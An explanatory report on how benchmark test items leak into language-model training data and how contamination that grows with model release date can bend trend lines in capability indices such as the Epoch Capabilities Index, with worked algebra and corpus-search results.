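# Benchmark contamination that grows with model release date, and what it does to trends in AI progress

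## Benchmarks, training cutoffs and contamination

Benchmark contamination occurs when a test's questions appear in a model's training data, so the model's score no longer reliably measures how well it handles new questions. Large language models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public internet, where many benchmarks are published too. Contamination also makes AI progress harder to track over time. A benchmark stays the same after publication while each generation of models is trained on more recent text, so its questions are more likely to be in the training data of newer models than of older ones.

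OpenAI researchers published GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, in October 2021. A model's training cutoff is the date after which no data entered its training. OpenAI gives a cutoff of September 2021 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and October 2023 for the newer GPT-4o. By those dates, GPT-3.5's training data ends a month before the problems became public, while GPT-4o's could include two years of web pages, code repositories and worked solutions that contain them. If GPT-4o gets more of the problems right, some of the difference may come from better mathematics and some from familiarity with the problems, and the two scores alone can't separate these effects. GPT-3.5 is also a less clean comparison than its stated cutoff implies. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models on dated news events and found that the knowledge of one version of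 GPT-3.5 dropped off in two steps, in September 2021 and April 2022, which suggests that some of its training data is newer than GSM8K.

### From a score to a trend line

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon of interest. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. This report calls a single question or problem an item, as does *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators. The items matter mainly as a sample from the much larger set that somebody could have written. A score of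 90% is interesting because it suggests that the model would get about 90% of the others right too, but that inference is much weaker if the model has already seen the sample.

To measure the trend in AI progress, analysts plot each model's score against its release date and fit a line through the best models of each period. They treat the slope as the speed of progress, and the horizontal distance between two lines, such as one for American models and one for Chinese models, as a lag in months. Models soon get nearly everything right on any one test, so many analysts combine several benchmarks into a single scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering, the top score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without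 that ability.

Forecasters use these slopes to judge whether AI progress is speeding up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd writes that the clearest sign of acceleration would be an upward curve in benchmark results, and he begins with Epoch AI's index, which combines 37 benchmarks. AI laboratories also use the slopes to judge the risks of their own models. Anthropic (2026) included its own version of the index in the system card (a published report of capability and safety tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. The slope matters there because Anthropic treats a doubling of the speed of AI progress as a threshold for the risks of automated research, according to *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay by the AI safety group Redwood Research.

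Governments also use benchmarks to estimate how far one model lags behind others. In May 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. It used 16 benchmarks, 35 models and a scale on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the same model looked level with American models only two months older. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), using 70 cybersecurity tasks, matched it with a model released five months earlier. The three sets of tests cover different subjects, and CAISI's includes two that are not public, so the disagreement doesn't prove contamination, but it gives an idea of how much an estimate that matters to policy can change with the choice of tests.

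### Why cutoff and release date differ

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a huge general corpus. In post-training, it learns from instructions with example answers and from people's preferences between answers. Developers also use reinforcement learning at this stage, rewarding the model for succeeding at tasks a computer can mark, such as mathematics and programming problems. Test items can enter the training data at either stage.

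The training cutoff is the date after which no data entered training, as stated by the developer or estimated by outsiders. It usually comes before the release date because the developer still has to finish training and test the model, but the gap varies widely. Anthropic's documentation page for Claude Fable 5.1 lists a release date of 1 September 2026 and a cutoff of June 2026. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 with a stated cutoff of July 2024, thirteen months earlier, and Pęzik and colleagues found that the model's knowledge of the news dropped off as early as September 2023. Successive models can also share a cutoff. Anthropic lists June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2 as well, so a chart by release date shows the two Fable models at different points even though, going by their stated cutoffs, they had the same amount of time to absorb a public test.

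Some developers publish two cutoff dates for one model, and the choice between them matters when checking for contamination. Anthropic gives February 2025 as the "reliable knowledge cutoff" of Claude Haiku 4.5, the date through which its knowledge is most extensive, but according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data ends in July 2025. If a test was published in April 2025, an evaluator who used the earlier date would wrongly conclude that the model could not have seen any of its items.

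Training data also covers the period before the cutoff unevenly. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the "effective cutoff", the date to which a model's knowledge of a particular source corresponds, and found that it often lies far from the reported cutoff and differs between sources within the same training data. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4's developer states a cutoff of January 2025, but the model's knowledge of the news thins out from February 2023 and stops only in December 2024. A model with a late cutoff could therefore have seen a benchmark item in training, but the cutoff does not show whether the relevant page was in the data.

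### How test items reach training data

Few of the routes by which benchmark items reach training data require cheating. A benchmark is commonly first published as a file in a repository. Other people copy the repository, add the items to larger datasets and discuss individual questions in forums. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that these copies quickly become hard to exclude from a new training corpus. Users also post solutions that include the reasoning as well as the answer. Items can also enter training data in translation, in paraphrase or in a new format. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, count all of these as the same leak, because keeping the item private would have prevented them all.

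Developers filter their data, mostly by searching for matching text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussion, and text written by other models can survive the removal of exact copies. Model-written text has become important because developers now train models on synthetic data, which existing models generate, and on the answers of stronger models (distillation). If the model that produced this text has learned a benchmark, its output can carry reworded items into the new model's training data, even if nobody downloads the test.

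Benchmark items can enter a model more directly through post-training. Developers write, commission and buy large collections of tasks with checkable answers, and they can take such tasks from a public benchmark or model new ones on it. Open projects that publish their filters can also include benchmark items by mistake. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports finding verbatim items from ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, in a reinforcement-learning dataset for the open model Olmo 3. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

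Some items are older than the benchmark that contains them. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks in their review reuse material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, so a model's training data may include a benchmark's questions even if the model's cutoff precedes the benchmark's publication. Training data can also include the source material for a private test. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a genomics test built from published case reports, which were already on the web even though the test itself never leaks.

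Spiesberger and colleagues note that training corpora have grown by a factor of thousands since 2020. Unless filtering has improved in proportion, we would expect them to contain more test items.

### Exact, near-duplicate and semantic exposure

Exposure means that a model's training data included a test item, its answer or a close equivalent. Researchers differ on how close an equivalent has to be. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programming tasks, includes the item "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure."

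In exact exposure, this sentence appears in the training data word for word, though the formatting may differ. In near-duplicate exposure, most of the wording survives, and the usual way to detect it is to compare runs of consecutive words. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a typical rule that converts text to lower case, strips the punctuation, and flags any pair of texts whose eight-word runs overlap with a similarity of at least 0.8. A small change in wording can defeat such rules when the item is short. The MBPP instruction alone has ten words, so it contains only three eight-word runs, and replacing "flatten" with "unnest" changes all three.

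Semantic exposure is a match in content with little or no match in wording. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate when learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. For the MBPP instruction they found one in Olmo 3's training data, a function with different names and a different method that flattens a list by calling itself on each inner list. The definition in *DCR* (2025) is wider. It requires only that some measure of similarity between a training text *d* and a benchmark item *b* reach a chosen threshold, Sim(*d*, *b*) ≥ θ, and the accompanying example pairs a test sentence about Donald Trump being the 47th president with a training sentence about Kamala Harris losing the 2024 election. With a threshold as loose as that, exposure shades into ordinary knowledge of the world, which plenty of tests are meant to measure. A report that some percentage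 of a benchmark is "contaminated" therefore means little without the matching rule behind it. (Training on tasks that merely resemble a benchmark's, with none of its items present, is a different thing again and can also raise scores.)

### What exposure does to a score

Exposure means that a model's training data included test items. It becomes contamination when it makes the model's score an unreliable measure of ability on unseen items, so exposure can occur without contamination. Angulo and colleagues give the example of two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by working through the questions and the other with prior access to the answer key. They count prior access as contamination only when it lets a system reach its score by some means other than the ability the test is meant to measure.

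The exposure effect is the difference between a model's score and the score it would have had without exposure to the test items. If a model scores 90% and would otherwise have scored 84%, the effect is six percentage points. To measure the 84% directly, a developer would have to train the same model again with the test items removed. This is very expensive at the scale of a commercial model, so researchers estimate the score from substitutes of varying quality.

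There are three things to find out for any public test and series of models: whether the test items were in the training data, whether their presence raised scores, and whether the rise was larger for models released later.

Finding a copy of a benchmark item in a model's training data does not show that it raised the model's score. The copy may be one page among trillions of words, from which the model retained nothing useful. It may lack the answer or give a wrong one. The model may also have been able to solve the item without it. Failing to find a copy can be equally uninformative, because many developers keep their training data private. For those models, Angulo and colleagues think "unknown" is often the only truthful entry.

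Even if exposure to benchmark questions is proven to raise scores, it may not change the slope of the trend. If exposure adds five points to every model, scores rise but the slope stays the same. The slope changes only if the gain varies with release date. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that the risk is greatest for frontier models whose developers refresh their training corpora often. That is a reason to expect more exposure in newer models, but not necessarily a larger effect on their scores. Developers may have become better at filtering, and a stronger model has fewer wrong answers left for exposure to correct, so the effect could just as well shrink over time.

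Writers do not always separate the claim that contamination inflates scores from the claim that it distorts trends. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) moves from the first to the second in a single sentence, saying that scores are inflated and that the apparent rate of progress therefore diverges from the real one. This follows only if the inflation changed over time. Bean and colleagues judge that contamination has likely contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores. They may well be right, but this is a claim about a trend, and the evidence they cite is that models do markedly worse on newly written questions of the same kind. That drop helps show how much exposure raised a model's score. Whether GPT-4o gained more from exposure than earlier models did has to be measured separately.

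## How growing exposure bends a trend line

If newer models gain more from exposure than older ones, simple algebra gives the size of the distortion for a single benchmark. An index that combines many benchmarks requires more care, because an inflated score on one test can change the estimates for models that were never tested on it. Formulas, derivations and worked examples in this section are this report's own unless a source is named.

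### One benchmark

Let *p* be a model's accuracy without exposure, *e* the share of the benchmark's items that were in its training data, and *g* the chance that exposure turns a miss into a hit. Exposure can only rescue items that the model would otherwise get wrong, which make up a share 1 − *p* of the test, so

score = *p* + *e*·*g*·(1 − *p*)

Suppose the true accuracy of the best models rises from 50% to 70% in two years. The first model's training data ends before the benchmark comes out, so *e* is 0 and the model scores 50%. For the second model, 30% of the items have reached the training data, and exposure corrects half of the misses among them, so *e*·*g* is 0.15. Without exposure, the second model would miss 30% of all items. It recovers 15% of those misses and scores 74.5%. The measured gain is 12.25 points a year and the true gain is 10, so exposure accounts for a little under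 a fifth of the apparent progress.

The formula assumes that exposure is unrelated to difficulty, which may be wrong. Esposito and Zhang argue that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because specialists write the hard ones in controlled settings and those circulate less. In that case, much of the exposure falls on items the model would have solved anyway, and the score rises by less than 4.5 points. The formula still works if *e* is the exposed share of only the items the model would miss without exposure. The formula also leaves out cases where exposure lowers the score, for example when the copy in the training data gives a wrong answer.

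### Level and slope

The exposure effect here is *e*·*g*·(1 − *p*), the second term of the formula. A constant effect raises the trend line without changing its slope, so the slope is off by exactly the rate at which the effect changes. In the example, the effect grows from 0 to 4.5 points in two years, which accounts for the extra 2.25 points a year.

When every model has seen a test to the same degree, weaker models gain more from the exposure, so progress in percentage points looks somewhat slower than it is. Suppose *e* had been 0.3 for the first model too. It would have scored 57.5% instead of 50%, and the gain to 74.5% would look like 8.5 points a year instead of the true 10.

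The error rate makes the condition for the opposite case easier to state. Rearranging the formula gives

1 − score = (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*·*g*)

so exposure removes a fraction *e*·*g* of a model's errors, however many there are. Progress looks too fast only while *e*·*g* grows faster, in proportional terms, than the true error rate falls. This can stop happening even though exposure continues to build up. The table extends the example by two years, with true accuracy and exposure both rising at the same pace as before.

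| Year | True accuracy | Share of items exposed | Score | Exposure effect, points | Exposure effect, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.3 | 74.5% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 90% | 0.6 | 93% | 3.0 | 0.39 |

In the second pair of years, the score rises by 9.25 points a year, more slowly than true accuracy. Exposure has doubled, but a model with a true accuracy of 90% has few errors left for exposure to remove. The effect of exposure, in percentage points, must shrink towards zero as true accuracy approaches 100%.

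The last column behaves differently. Log-odds are the logarithm of the share correct divided by the share wrong, so 50% is 0, 70% is 0.85 and 90% is 2.20. Many capability scales use them because a step from 98% to 99% halves the errors and arguably deserves more credit than a step from 50% to 51%. On this scale the exposure effect is

ln(1 + *e*·*g*·(1 − *p*)/*p*) − ln(1 − *e*·*g*)

As *p* approaches 1, the first term vanishes and the effect approaches −ln(1 − *e*·*g*), which is 0.16 for the exposure of year 2 and 0.36 for the exposure of year 4. Removing a fixed fraction of the errors always raises the log-odds, even when it barely changes the percentage. In the second pair of years, the measured gain in log-odds is 1.51, still larger than the true gain of 1.35. So the same contaminated test can make progress look too slow on a chart of percentages and too fast in an index built on log-odds.

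### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a stitched index, meaning that the models that took more than one benchmark provide the links between them. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It gives each model *m* a capability C_m, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b, and predicts

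score(*m*, *b*) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In log-odds the equation is a straight line, α_b(C_m − D_b), with slope α_b. A steeper benchmark separates models of similar capability more sharply, but over a narrower range of capability.

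Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimise the squared gap between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty on large values. Adding the same constant to all capabilities and difficulties doesn't change the predictions, and neither does dividing them all by some factor and multiplying the slopes by it. To fix the constant and the factor, they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

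The analyst uses release dates only after this fit, to draw the trend line through the leading models. Using data from 2023 onwards, Ho and colleagues found a trend of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Adding the sparse data from earlier years lowered the estimate to 0.42. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The live index uses the same equation but a different scale and fitting method. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so 0.55 of the original units is roughly 13 points. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the fit is now Bayesian, which means it produces a range of plausible values for each quantity. It starts from wide, flat assumptions about capability and difficulty, and it includes no assumption about how either relates to release date.

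The same amount of exposure distorts a capability estimate more when the benchmark has a shallower slope. Epoch AI lists a slope of 0.08 per index point for WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and 0.21 for the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. An exposure effect of 0.22 in log-odds, as in year 2 of the example, would add 2.8 index points to an estimate from a test with WeirdML's slope and 1.1 points to one from a test with ARC-AGI's. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, those are about ten weeks and four weeks of progress. The model's overall index value would rise by less because it also depends on the model's other scores.

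The fitting method also affects how much a nearly saturated test counts. Under least squares, a score of 93% carries about 7% as much information about capability as a score of 50%, because the curve is nearly flat there. The Bayesian version assumes that scores near 0% and 100% are less noisy than scores in the middle. At a typical noise level (a standard deviation of ten points at mid-scale), this raises the 7% to about a third. Small exposure effects near the ceiling, which are large in log-odds, therefore have more influence on the current Bayesian index than on the original least-squares one.

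### Inflation that grows with benchmark age

Benchmark age is the time between a benchmark's publication and the release of the model taking it. Write t_m for the model's release date and t_b for the benchmark's publication date, and suppose that exposure inflates scores by an amount proportional to age. Measured in units of capability, the inflation is δ(t_m − t_b), where δ is the inflation per year. The score becomes

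σ(α_b(C_m − D_b + δ(t_m − t_b)))

The added term splits into a part that depends only on the model and a part that depends only on the benchmark:

σ(α_b((C_m + δt_m) − (D_b + δt_b)))

This is the original equation with a new capability C_m + δt_m and a new difficulty D_b + δt_b. The fit has a free parameter for each model and each benchmark, so it absorbs the inflation completely. Later models look more capable than they are, and later benchmarks look harder than they are. The predicted scores match the actual ones just as well as before, so checking the residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual scores, doesn't reveal the inflation.

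The measured trend then rises by the full δ. The index grows by 0.55 units a year if true capability grows by 0.45 and δ is 0.1, or if true capability grows by 0.35 and δ is 0.2, and the two cases cannot be distinguished using the scores. Unlike δ, the two adjustments that Ho and colleagues settle by convention change only the units and the zero point, not the speed of progress in one period relative to another.

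Two of their robustness checks bear on this problem but do not resolve it. In the first, they randomly dropped benchmarks and refitted the model a hundred times, which gave a median trend of 0.54. This is good evidence that no single benchmark drives the result. But inflation proportional to age splits in the same way in every subset, so each refit would contain the same δ. In the second, they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, and compared capability estimates from those whose results leading developers had published with estimates from those that no such developer had reported. The first group gave estimates 0.12 units higher, a difference that chance could easily produce (the average *p*-value was 0.22). This comparison tests whether developers favour the benchmarks they advertise. It cannot detect inflation that grows with age if both groups inflate at the same rate.

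The exact result holds only if inflation is shared across benchmarks and linear in age. When only one old test is inflated, the clean tests largely determine the capability estimates, and most of the inflation ends up in the old test's slope. If capability grows by 0.5 units a year and inflation on that one test by 0.1, the test looks 20% steeper than it is and the index is largely unaffected. Differences between benchmarks also cause misfit. If exposure added the same amount to the log-odds of every test of a given age, the inflation in capability units would be larger on shallow tests than on steep ones, and the two-part split would no longer be exact. In practice, this misfit would have to be distinguishable from the model's ordinary error to reveal inflation. Ho and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.0098 for their fit, so predictions are typically off by about ten percentage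 points.

Steady inflation from contamination can also hide an acceleration. It adds the same δ to the slope before and after a break, which leaves the difference between the slopes unchanged but moves their ratio closer to 1. Ho and colleagues found a break in April 2024, with slopes of 0.352 before it and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an acceleration. If δ were 0.1 in both periods, the true slopes would be 0.252 and 0.589, and their ratio of 2.34 would pass the threshold.

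Inflation that sped up in 2024 would instead look like faster progress. If developers had begun training on more benchmark-like material that year, and scores on all tests had risen equally as a result, the extra inflation would depend only on a model's release date, and C_m would absorb it whatever its shape. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an acceleration in three of four measures, including the index and METR's time horizon (the length of software tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people). An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that a shared measurement artefact could explain why these two agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence of acceleration if the same kind of inflation could affect both.

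### The age-period-cohort problem

Statisticians have known about this problem for decades from studying death rates, which vary with age, year of observation (period) and year of birth (cohort). Any two of these determine the third. A steady fall in mortality could reflect better medicine in each period or healthier generations, and the same death rates are consistent with both explanations.

Benchmark scores have the same structure. The model's release date is the period, the benchmark's publication date is the cohort, and the benchmark's age is the difference between the two. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) shows that if the slopes of the age and cohort effects rise by any number *s* and the slope of the period effect falls by *s*, the changes cancel completely. For benchmarks, this means that attributing *s* more per year to exposure and *s* less to capability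 fits the scores equally well, provided newer tests are assumed to be correspondingly easier.

Only the straight-line parts of the three effects are tied in this way. Data can identify the curves and bends in each effect, but infinitely many combinations of linear trends fit the data identically, a point that *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019) traces back at least to Holford in 1983. Inflation that jumped in a benchmark's first year and then levelled off would therefore leave a pattern in the scores that steady inflation would not, given enough scores to show it.

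Researchers usually get around this problem by adding an assumption. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025), a study of falling fertility in Puerto Rico, describes the common practice of setting the effects of two neighbouring groups, such as the two youngest age groups, to zero. It warns that such constraints change the estimates and should be based on theory. *A stratified age-period-cohort model for spatial heterogeneity in all-cause mortality* (2018) argues that the problem has no genuine solution, whatever constraints people propose. A penalty or a Bayesian prior doesn't solve it either, because it selects one of the many possible answers without evidence from the scores.

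A model cannot learn from a test item before the item exists, so exposure to the item has no effect on the scores of models trained before then. Mortality tables lack this advantage. People can die at any age, so demographers have no age group in which they know the effect of age to be zero.

### Models that are older than the test

When a model's training data ends before a benchmark is published, its score on that benchmark should not be inflated. Inflation therefore stays at zero for training cutoffs up to the publication date and rises for later ones. This bend makes it possible to distinguish inflation from real progress.

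In a hypothetical example, an old test is published at the start of 2021 and a new one at the start of 2024. The new test is harder by 1 unit, and a model's score is inflated by 0.1 units for each year a test was public before the model's training data ends. For simplicity, each model's training data runs up to its release. A model released at the start of 2025 gains 0.4 units on the old test and 0.1 on the new one, so the new test appears harder by 1.3. A model released a year later gains 0.5 and 0.2, which gives the same gap. So does every other model released after both tests, so adding more of them would not help recover δ. A model released at the start of 2023 gains 0.2 on the old test and nothing on the new one, so the gap is 1.2. The 0.1 difference between the two gaps is the inflation for the one year between this model's release and the new test's publication, and dividing it by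 that year gives δ.

Such comparisons are scarce in the data behind the trend. Ho and colleagues list sixteen benchmarks released before 2023, but their main analysis starts with data from 2023, so it includes no model released before any of the sixteen. Using stated training cutoffs instead of release dates helps a little, as with GPT-3.5 and GSM8K. Newer benchmarks have many older models to compare, but these tend to score close to zero, where the curve is flat and scores are weak evidence of capability. Ho and colleagues suspect that this leads them to overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, even without contamination.

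Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ran into the same shortage. They treat contamination as a failure of what psychometricians call anchor items, the shared questions that put different groups of test-takers on one scale. These questions must be equally hard for people of equal ability in each group. In a set of 12 models and 11 benchmarks, 9 of the benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as a clean comparison. In a larger set of 69 models, the older ones were few and weak, and the estimated effect on GSM8K changed sign with the method of averaging. They got a stable estimate only with a benchmark released midway through the range of model cutoffs, so that exposed and unexposed models overlapped in ability. Models that could have seen that benchmark did better on it by about 0.25 in log-odds. This kind of comparison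 can still fail for the many benchmarks that reuse older questions.

### How one old test lifts later models

The algebra above assumes that exposure inflates every test at the same rate. A small example shows how the error spreads when only one test is inflated. Three models come out a year apart, with true capabilities of 0, 1 and 2. The old test has difficulty 0, which fixes the scale, the new test has difficulty 1, and both have a slope of 1. The first model takes only the old test, the second takes both, and the third takes only the new one. Exposure adds 0.5 to the second model's log-odds on the old test, which corrects about a third of its errors. No other score is inflated.

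| Model | Score on old test | Score on new test | True capability | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | not taken | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 82% (73% without exposure) | 50% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third | not taken | 73% | 2 | 2.5 |

The fit uses the old test to put the second model's capability at 1.5. That model gets half of the new test right, so the fit also sets the new test's difficulty at 1.5, although it is really 1. The third model scores 73% on the new test, so the fit puts its capability at 2.5. This estimate is too high by the full 0.5, even though the third model has seen no test items. The residuals are zero because there are four scores and four unknowns: the three capabilities and the new test's difficulty.

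Overall progress appears to be 1.25 units a year instead of 1. All of the false gain falls between the first and second models, where measured progress is 1.5 units, while the step from the second to the third is measured correctly. A single contaminated link therefore raises the measured level of every later model by a constant amount, but does not keep steepening the line. The slope stays too steep only if the new test has also leaked by the time it is linked to the next one, and so on down the chain. If tests are replaced every five years and each is inflated by 0.5 units by the time it is replaced, the long-run trend is too high by 0.1 units a year. Retiring a saturated test does not undo this, because the links it provided still set the difficulty of the tests that came after it.

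Suppose instead that the first model had also taken the new test and scored 27%, as its true capability predicts. That score implies a difficulty of 1 for the new test, while the second model's scores imply 1.5. There are now five scores for four unknowns, and four of them conflict. A fit that weighted those four scores equally in log-odds would give a difficulty of 1.25 and halve the third model's error. It would miss each of the four by two or three percentage points, which is hard to notice when typical misses are ten points.

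In the real index, the chain has many more links, and most models have scores on several tests, which dilutes the error from any single link. Epoch AI notes that a model's value can shift when new results arrive for other models, because it fits all the data together. Some parts of the chain still have little data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a rebuild by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that adds human test-takers, has scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. The eight benchmarks that best define its group of older question-answering tests have no results for any model released after mid-2024, so today's frontier models connect to them only through intermediate models and tests.

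The lab suggests running these older benchmarks on current frontier models. This would fill gaps in the grid and replace a lot of guesswork about how the newest models compare with the old ones. It would not separate inflation from capability, because the frontier models were released after nearly all of these tests. Running old models on new tests would do that better, as long as the tests include some items the old models can solve.

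## Finding test items in training data and in models' memory

The distortions described above arise only if newer models were trained on more of a test's items, or gained more from that exposure. Researchers check for exposure mainly by searching large collections of training text for test items, or by prompting a model to see whether it can write out items that are not in the prompt. The searches suggest that new tests reach the open web within a year or so, but they don't show exposure rising steadily for every test. The recall tests show very large differences between developers, but so far only limited evidence of a trend over time.

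### How exact search works at web scale

Scanning terabytes of text for each question would take far too long, so researchers build an index first. A standard one is the suffix array, which lists every position in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For "banana", the six entries are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so a computer can count them by finding where that block starts and ends. Here, two neighbouring entries begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice in "banana".

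A suffix array takes up several times as much storage as the text it indexes. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a compressed relative called the FM-index. Its version stores one in 32 of the suffix array's entries and recomputes the others from a rearranged copy of the text. The index is 44% of the size of the text. One machine indexed 46 terabytes in 50 days, and counting how often a phrase occurs then takes seconds.

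To decide whether a test item is in a corpus, Xu and colleagues cut the question into overlapping stretches of 50 characters, one starting at each word, and look up every stretch:

η = stretches that occur in the corpus / all stretches

They call an item "dirty" if η is at least 80%, "clean" if η is below 20%, and "suspicious" in between. For reading tests, they search for the passage instead of the question.

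This rule is strict. In a question with 40 stretches, changing one word in the middle breaks about nine of them, which lowers η to 78% and moves the item from dirty to suspicious. HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, has no dirty items in one large corpus, but 341 of the 1,000 checked are suspicious. The search is also case-sensitive and cannot find paraphrases, so it would miss semantic duplicates like those Spiesberger and colleagues found in Olmo 3's data.

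### What the searches found

Xu and colleagues searched for items from 24 benchmarks in four corpora. Two are public training datasets, The Pile (1.3 terabytes, with text up to 2020) and DCLM-baseline (17 terabytes, with text up to 2022). The other two are single snapshots of the web taken in early 2025 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that supplies much of the text in language models' training data. The table gives the share of dirty items for seven of the benchmarks. SQuAD tests reading comprehension. ARC-Challenge tests school-level science, and GPQA tests graduate-level science. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro cover many academic subjects, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

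| Benchmark | Published | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (passages) | 2016 | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 33.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2018 | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% | 4.0% |
| MMLU | 2020 | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% | 9.0% |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| GPQA | 2023 | 0% | 0% | 0.89% | 2.01% |
| AIME 2024 | 2024 | 0% | 0% | 10.00% | 3.33% |
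| MMLU-Pro | 2024 | 5.9% | 16.2% | 7.1% | 5.4% |

AIME 2024 and GPQA best fit the simple pattern of contamination increasing in newer corpora. Neither has dirty items in the two older corpora, which was inevitable because neither set of questions had been published by 2022. In the January 2025 crawl, 3 of 30 AIME problems (10.00%) and 4 of 448 GPQA questions (0.89%) are dirty. These counts are tiny, but they show that some questions were on the open web about a year after publication. One of the GPQA matches comes from a blog post that quotes a question without giving the answer.

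GSM8K's rate also rises, from 0.2% to 5.5%, but most of the matches come from a single dataset on Hugging Face. Its makers added wrong steps and wrong answers to GSM8K problems to test whether models notice errors. A model trained on those pages would see the questions but learn nothing useful about the answers. Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the dirty items. Overall, it classified 30% of those in the January crawl as containing the question without the correct answer, compared with 11% in DCLM.

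The January crawl, the newest text, has a lower dirty rate than DCLM for most older tests. Of the 24 benchmarks, eleven have a lower dirty rate in the January crawl than in DCLM, seven have a higher rate, and six have no dirty items in either. The seven with higher rates all came out in 2021 or later. The eleven with lower rates either date from 2020 or earlier or reuse older exam and competition questions. MMLU-Pro, one of the eleven, came out in 2024 but draws partly on MMLU, and 5.9% of its items were already in the Pile four years earlier.

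### Corpus size, filtering and time

Xu and colleagues attribute the lower rates in the January crawl to differences between the corpora. DCLM is nearly twice as large, and its makers selected high-quality pages from about a decade of crawls, while the January crawl is one unfiltered snapshot. Filters that favour well-written educational text may also favour pages that contain exam questions, although Xu and colleagues did not test this. Because the two corpora differ in size, filtering and date, comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one of these.

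Two snapshots taken a month apart can differ just as much. From January to February, the rate for SQuAD passages jumps from 2.7% to 33.0%, the rate for OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, doubles from 14.6% to 30.2%, and the rate for GSM8K falls almost to zero. Because rates vary this much, the rate in one crawl is a poor guide to the trend. But developers usually pool many crawls, and an item counts as present if any of them contains it. Adding newer crawls can therefore only increase exposure, unless the developer removes the item. This is a better reason to expect growth than any of the rates in the table.

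Li, Guerin and Lin (2023), in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, came closer to a like-for-like comparison. They used a web search engine to find pages containing a test question and its answer, allowing for small differences in wording, and checked whether Common Crawl had captured those pages. They found 8.7% of MMLU items in the crawls from 2017 to 2020, and 29.1% in those from 2020 to 2023. The rates for CommonsenseQA and WinoGrande, two common-sense tests, rose by only 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points. MMLU's questions come from exams that students share and discuss online, whereas people wrote the WinoGrande questions from scratch.

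This comparison supports the claim that contamination of exam-based tests grew, but it probably overstates the growth. A search in 2023 cannot find pages that disappeared after 2020, so the earlier period will look less contaminated than it was. The comparison also ends in October 2023, before most of the models in today's trend lines were released. Al-Lawati and colleagues later cite it and reproduce its chart to support their statement that contamination has increased over time.

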